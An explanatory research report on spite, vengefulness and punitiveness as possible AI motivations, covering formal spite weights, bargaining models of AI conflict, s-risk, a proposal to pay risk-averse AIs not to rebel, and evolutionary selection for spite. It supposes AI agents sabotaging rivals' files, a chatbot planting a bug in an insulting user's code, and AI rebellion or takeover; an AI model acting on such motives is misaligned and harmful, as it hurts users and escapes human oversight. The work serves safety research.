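# Spite, vengefulness and punitiveness as possible AI motivations

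## What spite, vengefulness and punitiveness are, and how they differ from power-seeking

In AI research, spite means a desire to frustrate what another agent wants for its own sake. Vengefulness is spite towards agents that a system believes have done wrong, and punitiveness is a tendency to impose or recommend punishments out of proportion to the offence. Most accounts of dangerous AI goals instead describe a system that wants resources or influence and harms people because they are in its way. Researchers on extreme suffering, especially at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), have asked what would happen if a system also wanted others to do badly.

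Suppose two AI agents work for competing firms on a shared computing cluster, and one deletes the other's work. It may have needed disk space and cleared whatever it found. It may have wanted the rival to miss a deadline so that it would get the next allocation of computing time itself. It may have meant the deletion as a warning, because the rival had tampered with its files a week earlier. Or it may simply have wanted the rival to fail.

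The files are deleted in every case, but what would have prevented the deletion depends on the agent's motive. An agent that was short of space would have left the files alone if it had spare storage. An agent that wants computing time has no reason to delete them once the rival stops competing for that time. An agent that wants to deter has no reason to delete them if the rival is about to shut down for good and nobody else is watching. An agent that wants the rival to fail has a reason to delete them in all of these situations, and would accept some loss to itself to do it.

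Philosophers call a want intrinsic when an agent wants something for its own sake, and instrumental when the agent wants it as a means to something else. The agents that made the deletion for computing time or deterrence wanted the rival's loss instrumentally, and the agent clearing disk space did not want it at all. Only the last agent is spiteful, because it wanted the loss for its own sake.

A machine can have these motivations without having feelings. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, CLR's 2024 programme for measuring such traits, Taylor says that a system prefers a consequence if it chooses actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. On this definition, "the agent wants its rival to fail" is a prediction about what the agent will do in new situations, so one deletion is only weak evidence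 for it.

### Spite as a number

For two agents *i* and *j*, the simplest formal version is

U_i = m_i − α·m_j

where m_i and m_j are the material payoffs of the two agents (money, points, computing time) and U_i is what agent *i* tries to maximise. The spite weight α is the amount of its own payoff that *i* would give up to lower *j*'s payoff by one unit. At α = 0 the agent is indifferent to *j*. Below 0 it is altruistic, and above 0 it is spiteful.

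If deleting the files lowers the agent's payoff by 3 units, through effort and risk of discovery, and the rival's by 10, then U_i changes by −3 + 10α, so the agent goes ahead when α is above 0.3. At α = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. As α becomes very large, its own payoff hardly counts, and its behaviour approaches what Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls pure spite, in which an agent seems to be minimising another agent's utility.

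Economists and game theorists have used expressions like this for decades, though not always with the same sign. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) gives a version that Ledyard proposed in 1994, in which a player adds α times everyone else's payoff to their own, so a negative α represents spite. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, uses the same convention. Like the formula above, Morgan and Steiglitz's 2003 model uses subtraction. It subtracts the opponent's payoff multiplied by a "degree of spite" between 0 and 1, as described in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024).

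Morgan and Steiglitz took their notion of spite from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who used it to mean a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. The preference defined here is broader. An agent with α between 0 and 1 will accept a loss of *c* to hurt another only if the other loses more than *c*/α. Since *c*/α is always more than *c*, any attack it chooses at a loss to itself is also spite in Hamilton's sense. But an agent can also have this preference with an α so small that it harms others only when it loses nothing by doing so.

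The formula counts only material payoffs, but people also want things that no payoff table records. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. Such an agent could leave someone rich and wreck the one project that person cared about, and the formula would not count that harm. If *j* is spiteful too, *j*'s satisfaction depends partly on *i*'s losses, but accounting for this doesn't change how the formula ranks outcomes as long as the product of the two agents' weights is below 1. Putting U_j in place of m_j, giving each agent its own weight and solving the two equations together gives U_i = (m_i − α_i·m_j)/(1 − α_i·α_j), which is the simple formula divided by a positive constant.

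### Vengefulness and punitiveness

The definition by Macé and colleagues includes the words "at least under some conditions", which allow α to depend on the situation, as it does in most of the interesting cases. A vengeful agent's α is zero or negative until the agent believes that the other has done wrong, and then it becomes positive. Such an agent could be pleasant to deal with for years. Because the change depends on what the agent believes, a false accusation or a misread message would have the same effect as a real offence.

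Definitions of vengefulness differ on who its targets are. Taylor limits them to agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it. Macé and colleagues, who treat vengefulness and retributivism as one thing, also include agents that have broken some norm. This report uses their broader definition, under which there are more potential targets because a system could want to hurt people it has never dealt with.

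Levine's 1998 economic model, which *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* also gives, comes close to describing vengefulness. In it, the weight that a player puts on another's payoff is (a_i + λ·a_j)/(1 + λ), where a_i and a_j are the two players' own levels of altruism and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the first player cares about the character of the second. A mildly altruistic player with a_i = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 puts a weight of about +0.13 on the payoff of a neutral player (a_j = 0), but about −0.13 on that of a spiteful player (a_j = −0.8), so it will give up some of its own payoff to harm the spiteful player. Levine's player reacts to the other's character, whereas a vengeful agent reacts to what it thinks the other has done, but both show how a system could seem altruistic with well-behaved partners and turn spiteful with others.

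With group-specific spite, α depends on who the other agent is. For example, a system might have a positive α towards a competing developer's models or the citizens of one country, and treat everybody else decently.

Punitiveness, by contrast, is a pattern of behaviour. Taylor classes it as a propensity, meaning a tendency to act in one way rather than another, and the definition doesn't specify a motive. A system that moderates an online forum might recommend a lifetime ban for a first rude comment because it wants rude people to lose something they value. It might equally do so because it picked up the habit from strict rulebooks or overestimates how well bans deter, without caring what happens to the offender. Vengefulness can also exist without punitiveness. A judge with firm retributive views can want wrongdoers to suffer as an end in itself and still give only proportionate sentences.

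Taylor notes that researchers have to separate punitiveness from norm enforcement and deterrence, which developers may well want. This is harder than it sounds, because the definition requires a penalty to be "disproportionate", and that depends on facts such as how often offenders are caught. If the authorities catch one offender in fifty, a fine of fifty times the damage is roughly what it takes to make the offence not worth committing. To judge whether a system is punitive, researchers therefore need to know something about what it believed when it chose the penalty.

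Spite and vengefulness are conflict-related preferences, which make an agent more willing to enter or prolong a costly conflict. Macé and colleagues also include risk-seeking and excessive concern for honour or status in this class. Fighting usually widens the range of possible outcomes, so a risk-seeking agent is less averse to it, even if the agent doesn't care what happens to its opponent.

### Where spite and sadism come apart

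*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts. The definition doesn't require pleasure, so someone who thinks a criminal deserves to suffer and tries to bring that about counts as a sadist even if they don't enjoy it. Many acts that look cruel are not sadistic by this definition. For example, the crowd at a bullfight may have little empathy for the bull and enjoy the spectacle without intrinsically wanting the bull to suffer.

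A spiteful agent wants to frustrate the victim's preferences, whereas a sadistic one wants the victim to suffer. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, compares this to the difference between utilitarianism based on satisfying preferences and utilitarianism based on pleasure and pain. In people, the two motives usually occur together. For example, someone might make a show of eating meat to upset a vegetarian, violating the vegetarian's principles because doing so will hurt. Buhler calls this spiteful sadism.

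Buhler also gives cases where sadism is unlikely to involve spite. A sadist may hurt someone who consents, and not mind that the victim's wishes are being respected. A sadist has no interest in a target that seems to have preferences but no sentience (Buhler mentions Alexa and ChatGPT), though a spiteful agent could. Sadists also tend to want to witness the suffering, or at least to be certain that it happened, while a spiteful agent only needs the victim's wish to fail, even if the victim never finds out. An interest in physical rather than psychological pain also suggests sadism without spite, since physical pain has less to do with the victim's plans.

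CLR's writing does not always distinguish spite from sadism. In their examples of spite, Macé and colleagues mention valuing "harming" other agents, which could mean frustrating them or making them suffer. This ambiguity is probably minor for humans but could matter for AI systems, since a system that learned to lower its opponents' scores would be spiteful without being sadistic, and would need no notion of suffering. Buhler also gives a practical reason to distinguish them. Some spite may be worth having if it stops others from systematically bullying an agent, but Buhler sees no such use for sadism, so one might want to reduce sadism and leave spite alone.

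### Power-seeking

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or security against shutdown because these help with almost any goal. The standard worry is roughly that developers will build systems that make and carry out plans, and that some of these systems will pursue objectives the developers didn't intend. A system can achieve nearly any objective better if it has more computing power and nobody can switch it off, so it has reason to seek both. People could then lose control, and perhaps their lives, even though the system has no desire to harm them.

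The argument for expecting power-seeking assumes very little about what the system ultimately wants, which is a large part of its appeal. Power-seeking is a way of raising or protecting m_i, and it makes sense at any value of α. Spite, by contrast, is one of the things a system might ultimately want.

This is why spite and power-seeking can each occur without the other. A system with α = 0 that takes over a data centre to finish a calculation is seeking power but has no spite. A chatbot with no long-term plans that slips a subtle bug into the code of a user who insulted it is vengeful but is not seeking power; if anything, it has made its own retraining more likely. Spite can also get in the way of power, because the payoff a spiteful agent gives up to hurt someone is no longer available for other purposes. Still, a spiteful agent that plans ahead has the usual reasons to want power, and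 would use it to hurt others.

Punitiveness is independent of power-seeking for similar reasons. The forum moderator that issues lifetime bans might have no goal beyond dealing with the comment it is reviewing. A power-seeking system might choose to be lenient because it would gain influence faster that way.

The two motives also differ in how long they give a system a reason to hurt people. A spiteful system still has that reason after it has won. A power-seeking system with no spite has it only while people hold something it needs or could threaten it, though they may still do badly afterward from neglect.

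### S-risk, and why some failures are worse than others

In 2016, Althaus and Gloor defined s-risks, or suffering risks, as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", a definition quoted in *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of its publications. Suffering could reach this scale because advanced AI might spread far beyond Earth and last for a very long time, and so could contain or create vastly more beings than have lived so far.

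People who worry mainly about extinction can treat a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, as simply the bad outcome. For people who worry about s-risk, some outcomes are much worse than extinction. A universe in which an AI has replaced humanity with lifeless machinery has no value on most views, but it also has no suffering. A universe under an AI that wants other beings to suffer could be far worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore ranks indifferent misaligned systems above malicious ones, cooperative ones above uncooperative ones, and ones that don't expand into space above ones that do.

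People who don't give special priority to suffering can also agree with the first of these preferences. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects on preparing for advanced AI, includes the absence of spiteful preferences among desirable dispositions for a misaligned system. Part of its reasoning is that an AI that cares about all the resources in the universe would give up almost nothing by leaving humans to live well in the solar system. A slight concern for people, or a trade with some distant civilisation that has such a concern, might then be enough to save them. That depends on the AI having no active wish to harm them. With even a modest spite weight, the AI would count human flourishing as bad in itself, and the fact that sparing humans takes few resources would no longer be enough reason to do it.

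The ranking concerns only how bad the outcomes are and does not show that malicious systems are likely. Buhler, who thinks sadism is worth studying, grants that by default it seems very unlikely that any agent would ever cause suffering on this scale out of sadism. An indifferent system might also produce a lot of suffering as a by-product of something else. The comparison also holds only if everything else is equal. Buhler points out that sadism might go together with traits that leave fewer agents in lasting control of the future. If so, a world with less sadism could have more parties who might fight.

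### How the idea developed at CLR

CLR's interest in spite grew out of its work on bargaining. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research agenda on failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, including destructive conflict and coercion. It drew on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war even when a settlement would leave both sides better off. The states may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, or they may have private information about their own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Neither explanation requires either side to want the other to suffer. The agenda leaves open whether training many agents together would produce human-like bargaining, including a willingness to accept losses in order to punish those who seem unfair.

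According to Buhler, CLR was substantially interested in spite from 2021 to early 2024. In 2022, CLR published a sequence of posts on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broad abilities. In one post, Clifton considered what happens if conflict is not costly by an agent's own standards. One example was pure spite. Another was unforgivingness, where an agent that does not get its preferred settlement would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept a different one. Clifton thought these extremes unlikely, but placed them at the end of a spectrum of "conflict-prone preferences". Milder forms of these preferences leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Also in 2022, DiGiovanni and colleagues modelled the conditions under which evolution selects for altruistic or spiteful preferences.

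In a 2023 paper, Macé and colleagues turned from the abstract agents of these models to the training of AI systems. They argued for working on preferences in particular because agents tend to protect their preferences from change. If developers could make a system less spiteful early on, the effect might last even if their efforts to align it failed in other respects. Macé and colleagues said they were not confident that this could work.

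Taylor's agenda followed in June 2024 and moved towards experiments on existing language models. It introduced the term "s-risk-conducive properties" for properties that make a system more likely to start or escalate conflicts that lead to extreme suffering. These include dangerous capabilities, the lack of helpful capabilities such as the ability to find mutually beneficial deals, tendencies such as punitiveness, and preferences such as spite, vengefulness and risk-seeking. Taylor was still mainly concerned with suffering that one AI system deliberately causes in a conflict with another.

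CLR now lists that agenda as superseded. Its bargaining research continues in a separate programme on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off. Its work on malicious traits now focuses on personas, which are bundles of correlated traits that a language model can express as a character. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, which three CLR researchers published in December 2025, argued that training a model to show some of a persona's traits can bring out the others, so a model might become malicious without anyone training it to be. It also acknowledges that very advanced systems might have personas too alien for human intuitions to be useful.

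In its 2026 persona agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk shifted its attention from measuring these properties to understanding how they emerge and steering them. It also began to consider motives for creating suffering outside conflict, and so gave more weight to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The new agenda therefore covers an AI system with no rivals left to fight, which would have had little relevance to the bargaining research of 2020.

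## How spite makes destructive conflict and deliberate harm more likely

Macé and colleagues described two ways spite could lead to a catastrophe. A spiteful agent might fight over a dispute it could have settled, and it might also harm others with whom it had no dispute.

### Why rational agents fight

Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would have more if they had agreed on the same outcome beforehand without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that the usual explanations of war overlook this. A government may well expect to gain more from a war than it would lose, but its opponent could then offer it a deal worth at least as much. An explanation has to identify what kept the two sides from finding such a deal or sticking to it.

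Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked the same question about AGIs in 2022, assuming that each AGI maximises its expected utility. One answer is that agents have private information. An agent knows how strong it is and how much it minds fighting, but its opponent has to guess. The opponent may reasonably judge that a tough demand will probably work, and still end up in a war. Disclosure would help, but an agent may be unable to prove what it knows, or unable to do so without also revealing a weakness.

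Agents may also end up in conflict because they can't make binding commitments. A country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger may attack now because the neighbour can't credibly promise not to use that strength later. Even agents that can commit may make incompatible commitments. Two agents might each commit to rejecting anything below a certain share without knowing what the other has done, and the two shares might add up to more than the total available.

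AGIs might be better than governments at solving these problems. They could let an opponent inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor that carries out a treaty. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton modelled programs that can disclose information on the condition that the other side commits to an agreement. Such programs always have an equilibrium in which they waste nothing. But Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni doubted that these abilities would arrive in time. AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could redesign themselves, or might fall behind a rival while they tried. Transparency also can't fully remove the risk of clashing commitments, since agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will do.

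Bargaining may be more likely to fail between AIs and people. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining theory to this case and argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

These explanations all assume that both sides would rather avoid the fight. Fearon mentioned an exception in passing, a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake. The pure spite and unforgivingness that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni considered are exceptions of the same kind. Milder spite still leaves some settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, and their number depends on the spite weight α.

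### How spite narrows the range of settlements

In a simple illustrative example, two agents have to divide a pie of size 1. If they settle, agent 1 gets *x* and agent 2 gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, agent 1 wins the whole pie with probability *p*, and agent 1 loses c_1 and agent 2 loses c_2, whoever wins. Agent 1 has the spite weight α from the previous section, so it maximises its own payoff minus α times agent 2's.

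Settling is worth x − α(1 − x) to agent 1. Fighting is worth, on average, (p − c_1) − α(1 − p − c_2). Setting the two equal and solving for *x* gives the smallest share that agent 1 will accept:

p − (c_1 − α·c_2)/(1 + α)

The same calculation for agent 2 gives its own minimum. What is left of the pie after both minimums is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both agents prefer to fighting. If both have spite weight α, its width is

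(c_1 + c_2)(1 − α)/(1 + α)

Suppose that each agent wins with probability 0.5 and loses 0.1 by fighting. The results are then as follows.

| Spite weight α | Smallest share a spiteful agent accepts | Width of range if both have this weight | Width of range if only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.440 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 | 0.489 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
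| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.100 |

Macé and colleagues describe two effects through which spite raises the smallest acceptable share. First, the other side's losses partly make up for the agent's own, so c_1 shrinks to c_1 − α·c_2. Second, the agent cares more about winning, because a win leaves the other side with nothing. This makes the cost of fighting smaller relative to the stakes, so the formula divides by 1 + α.

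The last column of the table is more reassuring, because an agent can still reach a deal with a selfish one however spiteful it is, though it will demand nearly 0.6 of the pie as its weight becomes very large. When the two agents have different weights, the width of the range is (c_1 + c_2)(1 − α_1·α_2)/((1 + α_1)(1 + α_2)), which stays above zero as long as the product of the weights is below 1. The range can therefore disappear in this example only if both agents are spiteful. If both weights are above 1, each agent would rather see part of the pie destroyed than share all of it, so no division is acceptable to both.

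A narrow range does not cause a fight by itself. Two agents with α = 0.5 who understand each other and can keep their promises will settle somewhere between 0.467 and 0.533. But they have much less room for error than selfish agents do. Suppose each agent in a pair overestimates its chance of winning as 0.55. Two selfish agents would then demand at least 0.45 each, which still fits within the pie. Two agents with α = 0.5 would demand about 0.517 each, which adds up to more than the whole pie.

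Spite worsens commitment problems in a similar way. Suppose agent 1 expects to grow weaker and knows that, if it waits, the two agents will divide the pie in proportion to their chances of winning at that later time. If agent 1 is selfish, it will attack now only if its chance of winning will otherwise fall by more than 10 percentage points. If it is spiteful, with α = 0.5, a fall of slightly more than 3 points is enough.

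### When nobody knows who is spiteful

So far, each agent has known how spiteful the other is. Now suppose that agent 2 is selfish and makes one final offer without knowing how spiteful agent 1 is. With probability *q*, agent 1 has α = 0.8 and will fight if the offer is below 0.489. Otherwise, agent 1 is selfish and will accept 0.4.

Agent 2 can play safe by offering 0.489 and keeping 0.511. Or it can offer 0.4, which leaves it with 0.6 if agent 1 is selfish but leads to a fight, worth 0.4 to agent 2 on average, if agent 1 is spiteful. If *q* is the probability that agent 1 is spiteful, the low offer is worth 0.6 − 0.2*q* on average, which is more than 0.511 when *q* is below about 0.44. Agent 2 then makes the low offer, and a fight breaks out with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.3, the agents fight 30% of the time, even though each time there was a deal that both preferred to fighting.

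Agent 2's behaviour is an ordinary gamble under private information. It could arise without spite, because a selfish agent that loses only 0.011 by fighting would hold out for the same 0.489. Spite adds one more thing for opponents to guess, and it may be hard to settle by disclosure. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask how an agent could prove how much it values conflict relative to peace, even if it had an explicit utility function.

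The example also gives a reason for caution about the whole argument. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 has α = 0.8, it offers 0.489, and agent 1's spite gets it an extra 0.089 of the pie without a fight. Macé and colleagues point out that spite does not by definition increase the expected losses from conflict, and they worry that an AI would get worse offers if others saw it as less spiteful.

Even the possibility of spite can prevent fights if it is likely enough. When *q* is above 0.44, agent 2 makes the safe offer to everyone and no fights occur. Lowering *q* from 0.4 to 0.1 would therefore reduce the chance of a fight from 40% to 10%, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise that chance from zero to 30%. In this model, spite does the most damage when others can't tell who is spiteful and spite is uncommon enough that they risk making a less safe offer. Those conditions seem to fit a world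 in which developers have mostly trained their systems to be pleasant but can't fully check the result, though this is only a guess.

Vengefulness is a particularly difficult case of hidden spite, because others can learn little from an agent's past behaviour about how it will bargain after a quarrel. If a misread message raises α from 0 to 0.5 for two vengeful agents, their bargaining range falls from 0.2 to 0.067 just when they have a dispute to resolve. Fighting gives each agent new grievances, so a war between them may be harder to end than to prevent. In the limiting case of unforgivingness, two agents that prefer different settlements behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

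### Risk-seeking, honour and status

Fearon assumes that neither side is risk-seeking when he argues that a settlement always exists. Roughly, each side must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing. Fearon thought this assumption was safe for political leaders, who mostly want to keep their territory and power. He compared a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and named Hitler as a possible exception.

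The pie example shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose a fight destroys 0.2 of the pie, the winner takes the remaining 0.8, and the loser gets nothing. Each agent still expects 0.4 from fighting. Neither agent is spiteful, but each gets a utility of x² from a share *x*, so it values large shares more than proportionately. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to each agent, the same as a certain share of 0.566. Both agents demand at least that much, so no division can satisfy them both.

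A coin toss for the whole pie could satisfy the risk-seeking agents. It is worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0.32 from fighting, and it destroys nothing. But the loser of the toss would then rather fight than accept nothing. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni make the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site. A lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves to the result, so risk-seeking creates a commitment problem. Two agents with spite weights above 1 would reject even the coin toss, because it leaves the pie whole.

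Risk aversion has the opposite effect. If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, each will accept as little as 0.2, and the bargaining range grows to 0.6. An agent known to be this cautious may have to accept poor offers, but there are many divisions that both agents would prefer to a fight.

Current language models show little sign of being risk-seeking. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure payment and a gamble with even odds, to find the sure payment each model valued as much as the gamble. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, GPT-4.1's sure payment was 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1's was 9.29, while all three sizes of GPT-5.6 came within half a token of risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models. The study used only even odds, but an attempt to win a war or take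 over a country might have a low chance of success. The researchers also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

Researchers have said much less about honour and status. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent might accept and impose large material losses to protect its standing. In the pie example, suppose each agent loses 0.1 in honour if it backs down from a fight. This cancels out the 0.1 it saves by not fighting, so it will accept nothing less than half. The range then shrinks to a single point, as it does when both agents have α = 1.

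Unlike spite, wounded honour may be possible to work around in negotiation. If the agent minds being seen to give in, a private deal or a proposal from a third party could remove the problem. A desire for status is closer to spite when status means being ahead of others, since an agent can get ahead by harming a rival. But the agent may lose interest in the rival once its lead is secure.

### Paying AIs not to rebel

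If risk aversion makes settlements easier to find, developers might want to train AIs to be risk-averse. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that an AI's willingness to attack depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression, and suggested building systems whose demands would take little to satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, turns this into a detailed proposal for keeping misaligned AIs from rebelling.

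If an AI is risk-neutral in resources and gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, for example with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. This function never rises above 1, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to the AI than a few hundred dollars.

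Suppose this AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of *x* dollars. It cooperates if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which requires an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day when spread out over time. If its risk-aversion coefficient were 10,000 times smaller, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million, which Forethought considers possibly economical for a very capable worker. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a larger payment that it is less sure of receiving.

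The proposal depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought therefore does not expect the proposal to restrain an AI that is almost sure to win, and recommends building a long record of keeping promises while AIs are weaker. The AI must also want something that a modest payment can help it get. Forethought argues that this is a mild requirement because resources are useful for nearly any goal.

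Spite calls into question the less obvious assumption that the AI has nothing against the people it would be making peace with. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI loses *s* units of utility if people go on flourishing, which they do if it cooperates or if its rebellion fails. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 − 0.5s, and cooperating for a payment of x is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) − s. At s = 0.02, which is 2% of the most utility the AI could get from money, no payment is large enough. The cap on utility that made the AI's cooperation cheap to buy also limits how much money can make up for its dislike of people flourishing.

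This result depends heavily on the AI's low trust in the offer. If it were 90% sure of getting paid, the price at *s* = 0.02 would be about $84, and a deal would remain possible until *s* reached 0.8. So payment could still work on a mildly spiteful AI, but people would first need to earn more of its trust.

Forethought partly answers this by conjecturing that training an AI to be risk-averse in resources would also shape what it ultimately wants, because those wants have to be consistent with its choices about money. A spiteful AI trained this way might then be satisfied with a small amount of harm. But Forethought grants that an AI's preferences will probably depend on more than its wealth, and training on gambles over money may have little effect on its preferences about other people's lives. Another practical difficulty is that Forethought would let AIs spend their payments as they like,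 subject to safety vetting, which would presumably rule out the purchases a spiteful AI most wanted to make.

Early experiments suggest that risk aversion can be trained. According to Forethought, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also reports success in new settings, with models of 9 to 31 billion parameters trained towards a risk-averse character. The paper leaves open whether these models' preferences are coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation.

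### From lost resources to suffering

In the pie example, conflict only shrinks the pie, but other conflicts could also cause suffering. An agent whose opponent cares about people can gain leverage by threatening to hurt them, and it may carry out the threat if bargaining fails. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni therefore discuss surrogate goals. An AI with a surrogate goal would respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, in the same way as to threats against what its overseer values. An opponent could then threaten the harmless thing instead, and nobody would suffer if bargaining failed.

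Conflict of this kind can do great damage even if developers have aligned one of the systems. Macé and colleagues think such conflict matters most when at least one side is aligned enough to care about what people want, because otherwise human preferences would have little influence whether or not the AIs fought. They add that spite could keep aligned AIs from forming the alliances they would need to deter misaligned ones.

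A spiteful agent can also do harm when it has no dispute with anyone. It risks serious losses if its victim can hit back. If the victim is powerless, the agent may lose only some electricity and computing time, and a very small α may be enough to motivate the harm. Two agents with α = 0.01 would have a bargaining range of 0.196 in the pie example, barely less than the 0.2 of selfish agents. But an agent with the same α and nobody to restrain it would give up one unit of its own resources whenever that made others lose more than 100 units.

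Harm through conflict requires at least two parties that can hurt each other, while the danger of deliberate harm is greatest after one party has won. Better bargaining could prevent much of the harm from conflict, but it does little to protect victims who have nothing to bargain with.

The form of the harm depends on the motive. A spiteful agent might be content to block its victims' plans. A vengeful agent has a reason to keep wrongdoers alive, since it can't punish them once they are dead. A sadistic agent has a reason to create new beings to make them suffer, so even the extinction of all its existing victims would not end the harm.

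A takeover could make any of this worse by giving one system the resources to act on a large scale. But people who worry about s-risk care at least as much about what the winner would do with its power as about who wins. Conflict between systems that are each doing roughly what their operators intended could also lead to terrible threats without any takeover.

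## How competition in training could select for spite

In the bargaining example, a selfish agent made a better offer when it knew the other agent was spiteful, so the spiteful agent got a larger share. If developers keep whichever agents earn the most, they could end up with spiteful ones without intending to.

Economists study this kind of selection with the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents satisfy their preferences as well as they can, and their actions and their opponents' actions determine their material payoffs. Agents with higher material payoffs become more common. A spiteful agent's satisfaction at a rival's loss doesn't count toward its material payoff. As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, the older direct approach applies selection to the actions themselves.

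Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that, in almost every game, selection on material payoffs favours some agents that care about more than their own material payoffs. A disposition such as spite or altruism affects an agent's payoff directly, by changing what the agent does, and indirectly, by changing what others do in response. A slight disposition has almost no direct effect on the payoff, because it moves the agent only a short way from its best action. The indirect effect is usually larger, so a slight disposition towards either spite or altruism, depending on the game, raises the agent's payoff. In many games, it is altruism that does so.

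### Two producers

Suppose two agents run competing firms. Each chooses an output, x_i or x_j, and both sell at the price 1 − x_i − x_j. Production is free, so agent *i* earns

x_i(1 − x_i − x_j)

Two selfish agents each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. If the first agent instead has a spite weight of α = 1, it maximises its own profit minus its rival's, and its best output is 1/2 whatever the rival does. A selfish rival that knows this does best by cutting its own output to 1/4. The spiteful agent then earns 1/8 and the rival earns 1/16.

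The spiteful agent gains only because its rival produces less in response. If the rival had kept producing 1/3, the spiteful agent would have earned 1/12, less than the 1/9 it would have earned by being selfish. With a smaller weight, α = 0.1, the agent loses about 0.0003 if its rival doesn't react and gains about 0.0034 if it does.

The table gives an agent's own profit for three spite weights when each agent knows the other's weight.

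| Agent's α | Rival has α = 0 | Rival has α = 1/3 | Rival has α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| 1/3 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 |

Strong spite does best against a selfish rival and worst against a strongly spiteful one, which produces 1/2 whatever its rival does. The stable weight on spite is α = 1/3, because no other weight earns more against a rival that has it. Each agent then produces 3/8 and earns 3/32, or about 0.094, which is less than two selfish agents would earn. But a selfish newcomer would earn only 0.090 against them, so selfishness can't spread.

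Economists reached this result while studying altruism. In the working paper *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994, final version 1998), Bester and Güth asked when selection would favour caring about others. They considered only selfish and altruistic agents, and found that altruism was stable in some games and selfishness in others. In 2000, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov separately allowed for spiteful agents too, and found that spite was stable instead in the games where selfishness had seemed stable. Possajennikov reported in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that this holds for a large set of parameters.

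These results show that a spiteful population would resist newcomers, but not that a population would become spiteful in the first place. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that it would in a version of the game where the price each firm gets depends less on the other's output. Agent *i* earns x_i(1 − x_i − b·x_j), where *b* is the strength of that dependence, and the stable spite weight is b/(2 + b), or about 0.13 when b = 0.3. When *b* is between 0 and 2/5, a population that starts with every weight from full altruism to full spite will converge on this value. The proof of convergence does not cover the example above, where b = 1, although α = 1/3 is still stable there.

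### Why some games favour altruism

Economists call the agents' outputs strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one agent does, the less the other gains by doing more. Similarly, in the game of chicken, the more likely one driver is to keep going, the less reason the other has to do the same. Aggression benefits an agent in such games because opponents respond by backing off.

Actions are strategic complements when one agent doing more makes it worthwhile for the other to do more as well. Suppose the two firms sell slightly different products and choose prices instead of outputs. A firm that cares a little about its rival's profit will set a high price, the rival will respond by raising its own, and both will earn more. A spiteful firm would start a price war. Heifetz and colleagues derived a general formula which implies that, in the games they studied, complements favour altruism and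 substitutes favour spite, whether the agents' actions help or hurt each other.

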